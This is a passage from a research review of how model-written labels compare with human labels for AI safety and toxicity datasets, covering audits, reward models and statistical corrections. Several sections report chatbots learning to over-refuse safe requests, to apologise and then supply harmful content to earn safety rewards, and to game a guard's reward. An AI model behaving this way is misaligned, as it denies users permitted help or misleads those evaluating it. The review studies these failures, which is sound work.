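On average, the remaining labels are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly off. The guarantee assumes that new comments resemble the calibration comments, so it could fail when users invent a new kind of jailbreak or start writing in another language.

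With a 90% setting, the model's labels can still be wrong on more than 10% of the comments that people don't review. People review the comments for which both labels remain, and one of those labels must be correct, so every failure is on an unreviewed comment. If people review 40% of the comments and the method fails on 10% of the total, the model's label is wrong on one in six of the unreviewed comments. A developer who wants clean labels needs a much stricter setting than 90%.

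If only 7% of the texts in a collection are toxic, a system could miss every toxic text and still satisfy the guarantee. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tested a version that calculates the cutoff q separately for toxic and non-toxic comments, so that the 90% applies to each group. Their basic classifier had mislabelled 41% of the comments sent for review under a single cutoff and 35% of those sent under separate cutoffs. The extra protection for toxic texts therefore came with a larger share of unnecessary reviews.

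The researchers added a second reason to send a comment to a person, which was that human annotators would probably disagree about it. They measured disagreement as

d = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where a is the share of annotators who call the comment toxic. If 7 out of 10 do so, d is 0.6. The system predicts a range for d and requests a review if the top of the range exceeds a limit set by the moderator. This can catch a divisive comment even when the toxicity classifier is confident. But the system needs many human labels per comment to learn what divides people. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used only comments with at least ten, which few safety datasets have.

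*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on errors in the finished dataset. The system sends easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. The developer gets human labels for a random part of a calibration set, which the program uses to choose the two cutoffs. It estimates the error rate for each possible pair, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the cheapest pair whose estimate plus margin is below the limit. On a set of maths problems, this cost 78.5% less than using only people and kept the error rate below 5%.

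Zeng and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, logic, maths and code, where the correct answer is usually clearer than in a toxicity dataset. An overall error limit of 5% would also be far too loose for data in which 7% of the items are toxic, because most of the toxic items could be mislabelled without exceeding it. But the method can use other measures of error, so a developer could give more weight to missed toxic items.

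Conformal methods limit the likely number of confident errors as long as the calibration data remain representative, but they can't identify individual ones.

### Dividing the judgement between people and models

Developers can also use people and models for different parts of the same item. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset labeled this way, with 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompts with responses, or 34,248 items in total. Twelve annotators worked on the dataset, and each annotated item received at least three labels. These labels applied to the dialogue as a whole, so the team still needed separate labels for the prompt and the response.

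The team gave each prompt the label that a majority of people had chosen for the whole dialogue. If that label was safe, the team labelled the response safe too. If it was unsafe, three open models judged the response, and the team used their majority label. The models were needed to identify safe replies to harmful questions, such as refusals.

People supplied 86,736 labels. Collecting three separate labels for every prompt and every response would have taken about 155,000 labels, so this division saved around 44% of the work. Part of the saving probably comes from not having people label 5,200 refusals that a model wrote on request. At three labels per item, the human labels can cover at most 28,912 items, about the size of the dataset without those refusals.

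The rules can produce errors even if every annotator is careful. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a harmless question, people will label the dialogue unsafe, and the question inherits that label. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt that draws out a harmful response should count as unsafe, but labeling prompts this way could train a prompt filter to block innocent questions. The rules can also leave human mistakes in place. If people overlook a harmful response and vote the dialogue safe, the models are never used to correct the mistake.

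The model panel's labels may repeat some of GPT-4's mistakes. The team chose the models and prompts whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's, and WildGuard was trained partly on GPT-4's labels.

A label for the whole dialogue was nevertheless a poor substitute for a separate response label. Training a guard without the panel's labels lowered its F1 score on WildGuardTest's responses from 0.75 to 0.51, but lowered its score on the prompts only from 0.82 to 0.79. The comparison had no version with human response labels, so it doesn't show whether models label responses as well as people would.

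Having people read the dialogues also improved the policy. When a harmful text didn't fit any category, annotators could describe the problem in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware and fraud. These categories could not have come from a model restricted to the original list.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has both GPT-4 and a crowdworker judge each question-answer pair. GPT-4 first labels the pair and explains its choice. The crowdworker then sees the pair with GPT-4's label and explanation, and decides on the final label. The dataset is a successor to BeaverTails and has 265,000 pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. As in BeaverTails, a safe answer to a dangerous question counts as safe.

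Each batch of labels goes through three inspections:

- GPT-4 checks 20% of the batch. If fewer than 80% of those labels pass, people redo the whole batch.
- A human quality-control team checks 10% and requires at least 85% to pass.
- The researchers check 5% to 10%, and they too require about 85%.

The team introduced GPT-4 as an inspector because the human inspectors had become a bottleneck. The team had some reason to trust it, since it agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of labels, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers.

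GPT-4 both suggests the labels and inspects them, so a worker who corrects a wrong suggestion is probably more likely to fail its inspection than one who accepts it. Workers also have to redo a failed batch, which gives them another reason to accept GPT-4's suggestions. The human inspections can catch some of these errors, but a batch can pass with up to 15% of the checked labels in dispute.

People label just as many items under this arrangement, but it is meant to save them reading time on each one. The paper doesn't report how much. The main benefit may be consistency, which the team had found hard to achieve with people alone, even after extensive training.

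### Comparing the savings and the remaining errors

The table uses the GitHub study as its example of people reading selected items because Granite Guardian's unselected items did not become part of a labelled dataset.

| Dataset | What people read | Errors likely to remain | Can the developer measure them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 39% of the first 7,599 prompts | Toxic prompts with harmless wording | Only roughly, unless people read a sample of the discarded prompts |
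| WildGuard | 500 items, to check labels on 35,642 pairs | Any mistakes that GPT-4 makes | Yes for those pairs, but the audit doesn't cover the other sources |
| GitHub study | 1.5% of conversations, plus a check of 5,000 | Mistakes unlike those the validator learned from | Yes, from the random check |
| Aegis 2.0 | Most dialogues, with one judgement for prompt and response together | Wrongly inherited prompt labels and mistakes by the model panel | Only with new, separate labels for prompts and responses |
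| PKU-SafeRLHF | All question-answer pairs | Wrong suggestions that people accepted | Only with labels from people who have not seen the suggestions |

The GitHub study has the most convincing evidence about its remaining errors because the researchers reviewed 5,000 conversations to find out what they had missed, in addition to the 1,874 they reviewed to fix labels. Even so, people read only 5.5% of the dataset in total.

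For ordinary chatbot traffic, where toxic prompts are rare, the best choice is probably a cautious filter, with human review of the doubtful items and a random check of the rest. A dataset that a developer has deliberately filled with harmful examples has fewer safe items to discard, so it makes more sense to label everything with a model and audit a random sample. In both cases, the people checking the random sample should label the texts before they see the model's labels. Otherwise they may repeat the errors they are meant to find.

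## Do systems trained on model labels perform as well?

Label accuracy only roughly predicts the quality of a system trained on the labels. A classifier can learn the right rule despite scattered mistakes, because the correct examples outnumber them, but it will also learn any mistake that keeps recurring. Researchers have to train and test the system to find out how much the mistakes matter. Cheng and colleagues did this with older models and found that model labels generally helped on questions and hurt on responses.

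### German TikTok comments

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026) compares human and model labels more directly. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. The harm in these comments is in what the writer says about a group of people, whereas a chatbot prompt can be dangerous because of the reply the user asks for.

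A Llama model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of 277,902. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers set aside 1,200 comments with several human labels each for evaluation and used the other 3,800, with one label each, for training. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B labelled the whole pool. The crowdworkers and both models answered the same two questions: did the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and did it portray these groups negatively? A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

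Hakimi and colleagues then trained four small language models on each set of labels. They also tested active learning, which uses the classifier to select the comments whose labels are likely to improve it most. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530.

The table averages the results over the four classifiers. The score is macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for hostile comments and the F1 for all others. The active learning rows are for the strategy that picks the comments the classifier is least certain about.

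| Source of training labels | Labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People, random comments | 530 | $44 | 0.691 |
| People, active learning | 530 | $44 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2, random comments | 530 | $0.57 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.2, active learning | 530 | $0.57 | 0.706 |
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | Own hardware | 0.710 |
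| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.735 |

Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels performed about as well as those trained on the same number of crdworker labels, while those trained on Qwen3.5 labels did slightly worse. Using GPT-5.2 to label the whole pool gave slightly better results than the crowdworker labels at less than a tenth of the cost. The paper's headline comparison, 0.771 against 0.726, comes from the classifier on which GPT-5.2's labels did best. On another classifier, german-bert, human labels gave better results, and increasing the number of GPT-5.2 labels from 3,800 to 24,774 lowered the score from 0.736 to 0.718.

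The comparison is somewhat unfair to both human and model labels. Each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and the crowdworkers agreed only moderately (alpha was 0.43 in the main round), so a majority vote would have given cleaner labels at a higher price. But the same six people also labelled the test comments, so classifiers trained on their labels could have learned their habits and scored higher on the test as a result.

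Active learning helped a little with human labels but made no consistent difference with GPT-5.2 labels. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the Llama filter had already done most of the selecting. Active learning might help more with unfiltered chatbot traffic, where a random sample contains few toxic prompts. For this task, 24,774 model labels costing $28 trained a better classifier than 530 carefully chosen human labels costing $44.

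The balance between false alarms and misses depended on which model supplied the labels. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2.13 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, and those trained on GPT-5.2's full set made 2.15. With Qwen3.5's full set, the ratio was 3.23. Both models also labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile. GPT-5.2's rate on that topic was 49 percentage points above the human rate, and more labels from the same model would repeat the error. Few comments were about border control, so this had little effect on the overall scores.

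Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 14% of errors were made with confidence above 90% when the training labels came from humans, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers will therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the labels, but the model-labelled training sets were also more than six times as large, which could make a classifier more confident.

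How the researchers posed the task also mattered. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool hostile when they asked it a single overall question, and 21.8% when they asked it two. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised every classifier's macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also found that the labelling method affects the trained system. Its guard marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. On human-labelled tests, the guard did much worse when trained on words that three open models had unanimously marked than when trained on labels from the paper's own automatic method.

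### Relabelling difficult prompts

Developers of guard models often reuse labels from an earlier dataset and can lose track of where those labels came from. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training data and kept its safety and refusal labels. They describe these labels as human-annotated, although GPT-4 supplied many of them. They also had GPT-4.1 assign a harm category to each item labelled unsafe, and stated in the prompt that the item was unsafe. If the original label was wrong, GPT-4.1 would have had to choose a harm category for a harmless text.

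Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested what people could improve by relabelling some of these prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix, the full WildGuard dataset, and ran them on the rest. They selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students labelled these without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,275 prompts.

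The new label differed from the original on 27.5% of the prompts checked. On 15.2% it changed from safe to harmful, and on 12.3% from harmful to safe. The label changed from safe to harmful on 18.7% of prompts with an adversarial disguise, such as a fictional setting, compared with 7.0% of plain prompts.

The 27.5% rate of changed labels can't be applied to all of WildGuardMix, because the researchers chose only prompts on which classifiers trained on the dataset's own labels could not decide. Even on these prompts, a changed label isn't necessarily a corrected mistake, because the students often disagreed with each other (their kappa was 0.55). If about half the prompts were harmful, two students would have given different labels about 22% of the time, only a little less often than the original labels differed from a student's.

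The relabelling still seems to have helped. Ferrao and colleagues had a large model write reasoning to justify each label, then trained a smaller model on the reasoning and the label. The smaller model's mean F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels for the same prompts, and 0.822 with both the students' labels and their descriptions of the user's intent.

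These gains are small. When the researchers repeated a different training method with newly generated examples, the results had a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.013, so an improvement of 0.011 could be partly luck. However, training on the original labels may not have improved the model at all. If the model was Gemma 3 12B, as in the paper's main experiment of this kind, its average F1 on five benchmarks was 0.802 before any training.

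The descriptions of intent added as much as the new labels did. In one prompt, the user addresses the chatbot as a seasoned sharpshooter in a dystopian future and asks how to hit targets. The student described the user as wanting to aim better in a video game. A model trained on only the "safe" label would get no explanation of why the talk of shooting is harmless, and could learn the wrong lesson from it.

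### How Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels

Anthropic had already trained chatbots with a reward model based on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept human choices for helpfulness but used a language model to make all the choices about harmlessness. A short list of written principles, the "constitution", served as the labelling policy.

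The first stage taught the chatbot to improve its own answers:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
2. The researchers showed it one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and asked it to criticise its answer. It pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
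3. It rewrote the answer to remove the harm. The critique and revision were repeated with other principles, giving four revisions per prompt.
4. The researchers trained a fresh language model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage replaced the human comparisons:

5. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A separate feedback model received the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became a soft label.
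7. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
8. The chatbot then trained by reinforcement learning to score well with this reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the chatbot trained with model labels for harmlessness to be more harmless than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive. The chatbot trained only on human labels often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that", which Bai and colleagues traced to crowdworkers rewarding evasion.

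This result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model. The people who judged the chatbots were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who supplied the training labels had not been told this, so the older chatbot lost marks for behavior that fit the earlier instructions. The two chatbots also started reinforcement learning from different points, because only the newer one had gone through the first stage.

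After too much training on AI feedback, the chatbot became overly harsh towards users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it gave labels with probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

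### Human and AI feedback in the same setup

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which already had human labels, and had the model PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results because the order affected its choice. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each one to train a copy of the same small chatbot.

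People then judged each reply separately as harmless or harmful. They rated 64% of replies harmless before reinforcement learning, 76% after training on human feedback and 88% after training on AI feedback. The two kinds of feedback worked equally well for helpfulness. A chatbot that refuses everything would score 100% on harmlessness, so the 88% doesn't show how useful the replies were.

The AI labels had matched the human choices on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs, yet they produced the more harmless chatbot. Part of the explanation may be that many of the human choices were poor. It also matters whether mistakes are random. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a labelling process reverses a share e of the labels at random. The probability that a label favours A is then

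p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, this is 0.66. The preference for A is weaker, but A is still chosen more often, and with enough examples a reward model can learn that A is better.

If the labelling model always prefers the answer with an apology, the labels that disagree with human ones all favour apologies, and more data teaches the reward model to favour them too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, treats the AI's preference as a stand-in for the human one and warns that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the goal the chatbot learns. A labelling model that agrees with humans on 70% of pairs can therefore be harmless or cause serious problems, depending on which pairs make up the other 30%.

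In *HRLAIF* (2024), basic AI feedback made the chatbot win more head-to-head comparisons in human evaluations but lowered the satisfaction rate for its responses by 4.58%. The paper attributes the drop to labelling errors on certain types of task, which left the reward model unable to judge whether an answer was correct. A version with more reliable AI labels for those tasks raised satisfaction by 2.08%. This result mainly concerns wrong answers rather than toxic ones, but a chatbot could similarly learn to sound safe while still giving unsafe responses.

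### From a wrong label to a refusal or a harmful answer

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, and a model annotator labels a correct answer unsafe because of the word "kill". A response guard trained on many such labels will block the answer. A chatbot trained with these labels as its reward will learn to refuse such questions, because refusing scores better than answering.

The opposite mistake, labelling a harmful answer safe, teaches systems to allow or produce such answers. Suppose an answer apologises and then supplies the false tweets the user asked for. If the annotator labels it safe because of the apology, a guard learns to let similar answers through, and a chatbot learns that it can give the user what they want and still earn the safety reward by apologising first.

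Reinforcement learning can turn a rare labelling error into a common one. A classifier trains on a fixed set of examples, so an error that affects 1% of them stays at 1%. A chatbot trained this way writes new answers throughout training and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly, so a kind of answer that the reward overrates can become its usual reply.

A chatbot can learn to over-refuse even when the labels are correct. When Qwen Team first used Qwen3Guard as a reward, the trained chatbot refused nearly everything. The guard correctly rewarded refusals to help with crimes, but the training prompts all came from the harmful categories of a jailbreak dataset, so they included no harmless requests on which refusing would have been a mistake.

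The change barely affected scores on ordinary ability tests. The version of the chatbot that reasons before it answers scored 66.3% on competition maths problems, up from 65.6%, because the problems contained nothing to refuse. The second reward, which penalised refusals, fixed the over-refusal but lowered the same version's score on a test of scientific knowledge from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The AIMS study also used a model's judgement as part of a reward, but limited its influence. Ferrao and colleagues rewarded a guard for giving the same safety label as a person and for describing the user's intent faithfully, as judged by a Gemma model. They multiplied the parts of the reward, so a wrong safety label earned nothing however highly the judge rated the description. The full reward raised mean F1 on five benchmarks to 0.836, from 0.818 with a reward for the format and label alone. The judge agreed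 with a domain expert on 74% of a sample, compared with 80% for a second person.

### Faults in the human labels

Systems trained on human labels can learn the same bad habits. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is one of the best-known sources of human preferences for safety training. Crowdworkers compared replies for the harmlessness part without a definition of harm, as they did for Anthropic's red-teaming collection. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read roughly 4,200 of the conversations with replies that the workers had judged less harmful.

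Only 11.8% of the replies were acceptable, meaning the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. One researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable group would remain small even if many borderline cases were reclassified.

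To see what a model learns from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models without extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness comparisons and another on the full dataset. The table shows how often the models refused prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar.

| Model and training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
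|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The safety data made every model refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. Some of these refusals were probably failures to understand, because the researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. The models trained on the full dataset had learned to write replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking", a kind of failed reply that crowdworkers had often preferred.

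Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. In a test that put different groups into the same questions, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness data, so a model could learn to associate some groups with danger. Removing every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three.

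Lee and colleagues' comparison used the dataset the audit examined, so its human feedback was a weaker baseline than the word "human" suggests. But PaLM 2 chose between the same pairs of replies, so it also had no good option when both were harmful. Changing the annotator can't fix that, because a person or model has to write a better reply, as the chatbot did in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

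### Ratings and preferences give different labels

Annotators who rate each answer separately can mark both as bad. If they only pick the better of two harmful answers, the less harmful one enters the training data as the answer to imitate.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how much the labeling format changes people's labels. They took 720 items from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, each with two replies, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators rated each reply's quality from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better reply or neither.

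An annotator's ratings and direct choice matched only 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but in 12% of cases the annotator reversed their preference. Annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, so neither produced clearly better data. The items they disagreed on in one format had little overlap with those they disagreed on in the other.

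The annotators judged general quality, and half the items came from the helpfulness data, so the figures may differ for toxicity. People may also answer differently when they repeat a task in the same format, which the study didn't measure. Even so, a developer who converts ratings into preferences, or the reverse, shouldn't assume that the labels will stay the same. Comparing human ratings with model preferences would mix the effect of the format with the effect of the annotator.

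### When the test repeats the training labels

If one model labels both the training set and the test set, the trained system scores higher for copying that model's mistakes, a problem called circular evaluation. Suppose a test contains 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The model annotator misses 40 of the harmful ones, all of which begin with an apology, and labels everything else correctly. Two safety classifiers take the test. Guard A copies the annotator exactly, and Guard B labels every response correctly. Measured against the annotator's labels, Guard A scores 100% and Guard B scores 96%.

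| F1 score measured against | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model annotator's labels | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The correct labels | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The test ranks the guards in the wrong order because it counts Guard B's 40 correct detections as false alarms. A larger test set labeled by the same model would give the same wrong ranking and make it look more certain.

Testing with a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had small language models label the 720 items, by measuring how predictable each reply was to the model. Every pair of models they compared had a weighted kappa of at least 0.75, but no model agreed more than moderately with people. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and are now outdated, but stronger models also share errors.

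Qwen Team tested the chatbot that Qwen3Guard had helped to train, using WildGuard and a large Qwen model as judges. They didn't score it with Qwen3Guard because that would have rewarded any trick the chatbot had learned for getting high scores from it. A version of the large Qwen model had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, which might have made it lenient, but it was stricter than WildGuard. After the chatbot was trained with the second reward, the Qwen model rated 83.4% of the reasoning version's responses safe, while WildGuard rated 97.4% safe. At least one of the judges must be wrong about a substantial number of responses, and finding out which would require labels made independently of both.

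Circularity can also affect how researchers select the test items. The TikTok study has a human-labelled test set, so its main result doesn't depend on scoring a model against its own labels. But to include enough hostile comments, Hakimi and colleagues chose the 5,000 comments for human labelling partly by GPT-5.2's answers to the single overall question. Comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled harmless, including any hostile ones it had missed, were therefore less likely to be included. The team also used GPT-5.2 to check 500 comments that the Llama filter had discarded. It found no reference to immigration in any of them, but this check would miss any coded language that both models fail to detect. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a human check would be stronger.

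## How many human labels are still needed, and what do they cost?

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how often a model annotator is wrong across a whole dataset. Identifying which labels are wrong takes far more, because somebody has to read the items.

### What an audit of 500 items can establish

If the model and the people agree on a share p of the n items in a random audit sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

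1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

WildGuard's audit of response harm found 82% agreement on 500 items. The margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true agreement rate is probably between 79% and 85%. The size of the dataset hardly matters, because 500 random items are about as informative for a million labels as for 35,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The estimate is much less precise for a single kind of harm. If only 30 of the 500 items concern self-harm, the margin at 82% agreement is 13.7 points, so the model could be wrong on anywhere from about 4% to 32% of such items. The formula is also rough for samples this small. If the model is right on 25 of 30, the exact interval runs from 65% to 94%. A developer who wanted a margin of 3.4 points for each of WildGuard's 13 harm categories would need about 6,500 items.

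Estimates of missed toxic items have the same problem in ordinary traffic. If 7% of conversations are toxic, a random sample of 500 contains about 35 toxic ones, and only those 35 show how many the model misses. For a model that catches 90%, the margin of error is 10 points. The alternative annotator test needs fewer items, but it doesn't estimate the number of wrong labels.

With ordinary confidence intervals, the developer also has to choose the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* warns that these intervals generally lose their 95% guarantee when the developer uses the results to decide when to stop, such as by labeling 200 items and then adding more until the interval looks good. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because they are intervals built to hold at every stopping point.

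### A hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time

Suppose 7% of the 10,000 conversations in a collection are toxic. A model annotator labels 90% of the toxic conversations as toxic and 95% of the safe ones as safe.

| | Model: toxic | Model: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actually toxic | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Actually safe | 465 | 8,835 | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,095 | 8,905 | 10,000 |

The model's accuracy is 94.65%, but a program that called every conversation safe would score 93%. Only 630 (57.5%) of the 1,095 flagged conversations are toxic. If a guard were trained on these labels, more than two in five of its "toxic" examples would be harmless.

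The low base rate causes this. In a collection that was half toxic, the same model's flags would be right 94.7% of the time. A developer who tests an annotator on a balanced benchmark and then runs it on real traffic should expect many more false alarms than it produced on the benchmark.

### Correcting the total leaves the labels wrong

The model flagged 10.95% of the conversations, although only 7% are toxic. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true share from the model's error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give it as

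θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true toxic share, p is the share the model flagged, q₁ is the share of toxic items it catches, and q₀ is the share of safe items it passes. Here that is (0.1095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.0595 / 0.85, which is 7%.

The developer now knows that about 700 conversations are toxic, but not which ones. All 535 wrong labels are still in the dataset. To remove the 465 false alarms, people would have to read all 1,095 flagged conversations. The 70 missed toxic conversations are harder to find because they are scattered among the 8,905 that the model passed, roughly one in 127.

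Even the corrected toxic share is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it, which have to come from human labels. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about 465 safe ones, enough to estimate q₀, the share of safe conversations labeled correctly, to within 2 percentage points. If the estimate were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected toxic share would be 4.8%, and if it were 97%, the share would be 9.1%.

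Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies such errors, severely when the model is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this denominator for models that graded two chatbots' answers to exam questions. For one grader, it was 0.09 on the first chatbot's biology answers and 0.38 on the second's. When the correction used the same error rates for both chatbots, one biology comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The questions were not about safety, but a developer who measures an annotator's error rates on one chatbot's responses and reuses them for another's could get a wrong ranking in the same way.

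### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and measures the model's overall bias directly:

1. The model labels everything.
2. People label a random sample of the same items.
3. The developer works out how much higher or lower the model's toxic share is than the human one on that sample.
4. The developer subtracts this difference from the model's toxic share on the remaining items.

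In a sample of 500 from the hypothetical collection, people might find 35 toxic conversations where the model flagged 55. The model's share is 4 points too high in that sample, so the estimate is 10.95% − 4%, or 6.95%.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, that controls how much the model's labels count. At 0 the method uses only the human labels, and at 1 it is the same as the original version. The program picks the value that should give the narrowest interval, which in this example is 0.54.

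The table compares the methods when people label 500 random conversations and the model labels the other 9,500. The comparison uses the variance formulas that Chen and colleagues derive. The last column shows how many human labels would give an equally narrow interval without any model labels, a measure from *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

| Method | 95% margin, in points | Worth how many human labels? |
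|---|---:|---:|
| 500 human labels alone | 2.2 | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.4 | 420 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 | 570 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 1.6 | 920 |

The standard correction does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. The tuned method makes the human labels as useful as nearly twice as many, which is a good gain but far less than 9,500 extra human labels would give. The model's raw flag rate would have the smallest margin of error, at 0.6 points, but it is off by 4 points.

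*PPI++* reports that its tuning is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) qualifies this with a rule of thumb. For the model's labels to help, their correlation with the human labels has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 100. The hypothetical model's correlation of 0.69 is well above both, but a poor annotator checked on a tiny sample might fall below the threshold.

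### Design-based supervised learning

A developer may also want to know what toxicity correlates with, for example whether it is more common in one language than another. Uncorrected model labels can give badly misleading answers to such questions. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true answer only 40% of the time.

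Their method, design-based supervised learning, lets people read some kinds of item more often than others, as long as the developer sets the probabilities. A small program first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the text. Each item then gets a corrected value:

Y′ = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

Here g is the predicted human label, Y is the actual human label, π is the probability that the item was sent to a person, and R is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π weights each human-labelled item so that it also represents similar items that no person labelled.

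Suppose g is 0.2 and people read one such item in 20. An unread item keeps the value 0.2. An item that a person reads gets 0.2 + 20 × 0.8, or 16.2, if they call it toxic, and 0.2 − 20 × 0.2, or −3.8, if they call it safe. These values average out to the right answer over many items, but a toxicity of 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is useless as a training label. Egami and colleagues say their method doesn't cover tasks that need a classification for each document.

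In large samples, the method guarantees that the estimate centres on the true value and that the 95% interval contains it about 95% of the time, however biased the model is. This guarantee requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of human review. A routing rule that never sends confident "safe" labels for review breaks this condition, and adding a random check of those items restores it. The human labels must also be correct, and the whole collection must be available at the start, so the guarantee doesn't extend to next month's traffic.

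On a toxicity task with 500 texts, Egami and colleagues combined 100 human labels with labels from an older open model, flan-ul2. Estimates of the toxic share from the model's labels alone were off by 34.8 percentage points, and their confidence intervals never contained the true share. With the two sets of labels combined, the intervals contained it 94.8% of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 from the 100 human labels alone. The model's labels were right on only 56.6% of the texts. On a misinformation task, where they were right on 77.6%, adding them reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points, about what 135 human labels alone would have achieved.

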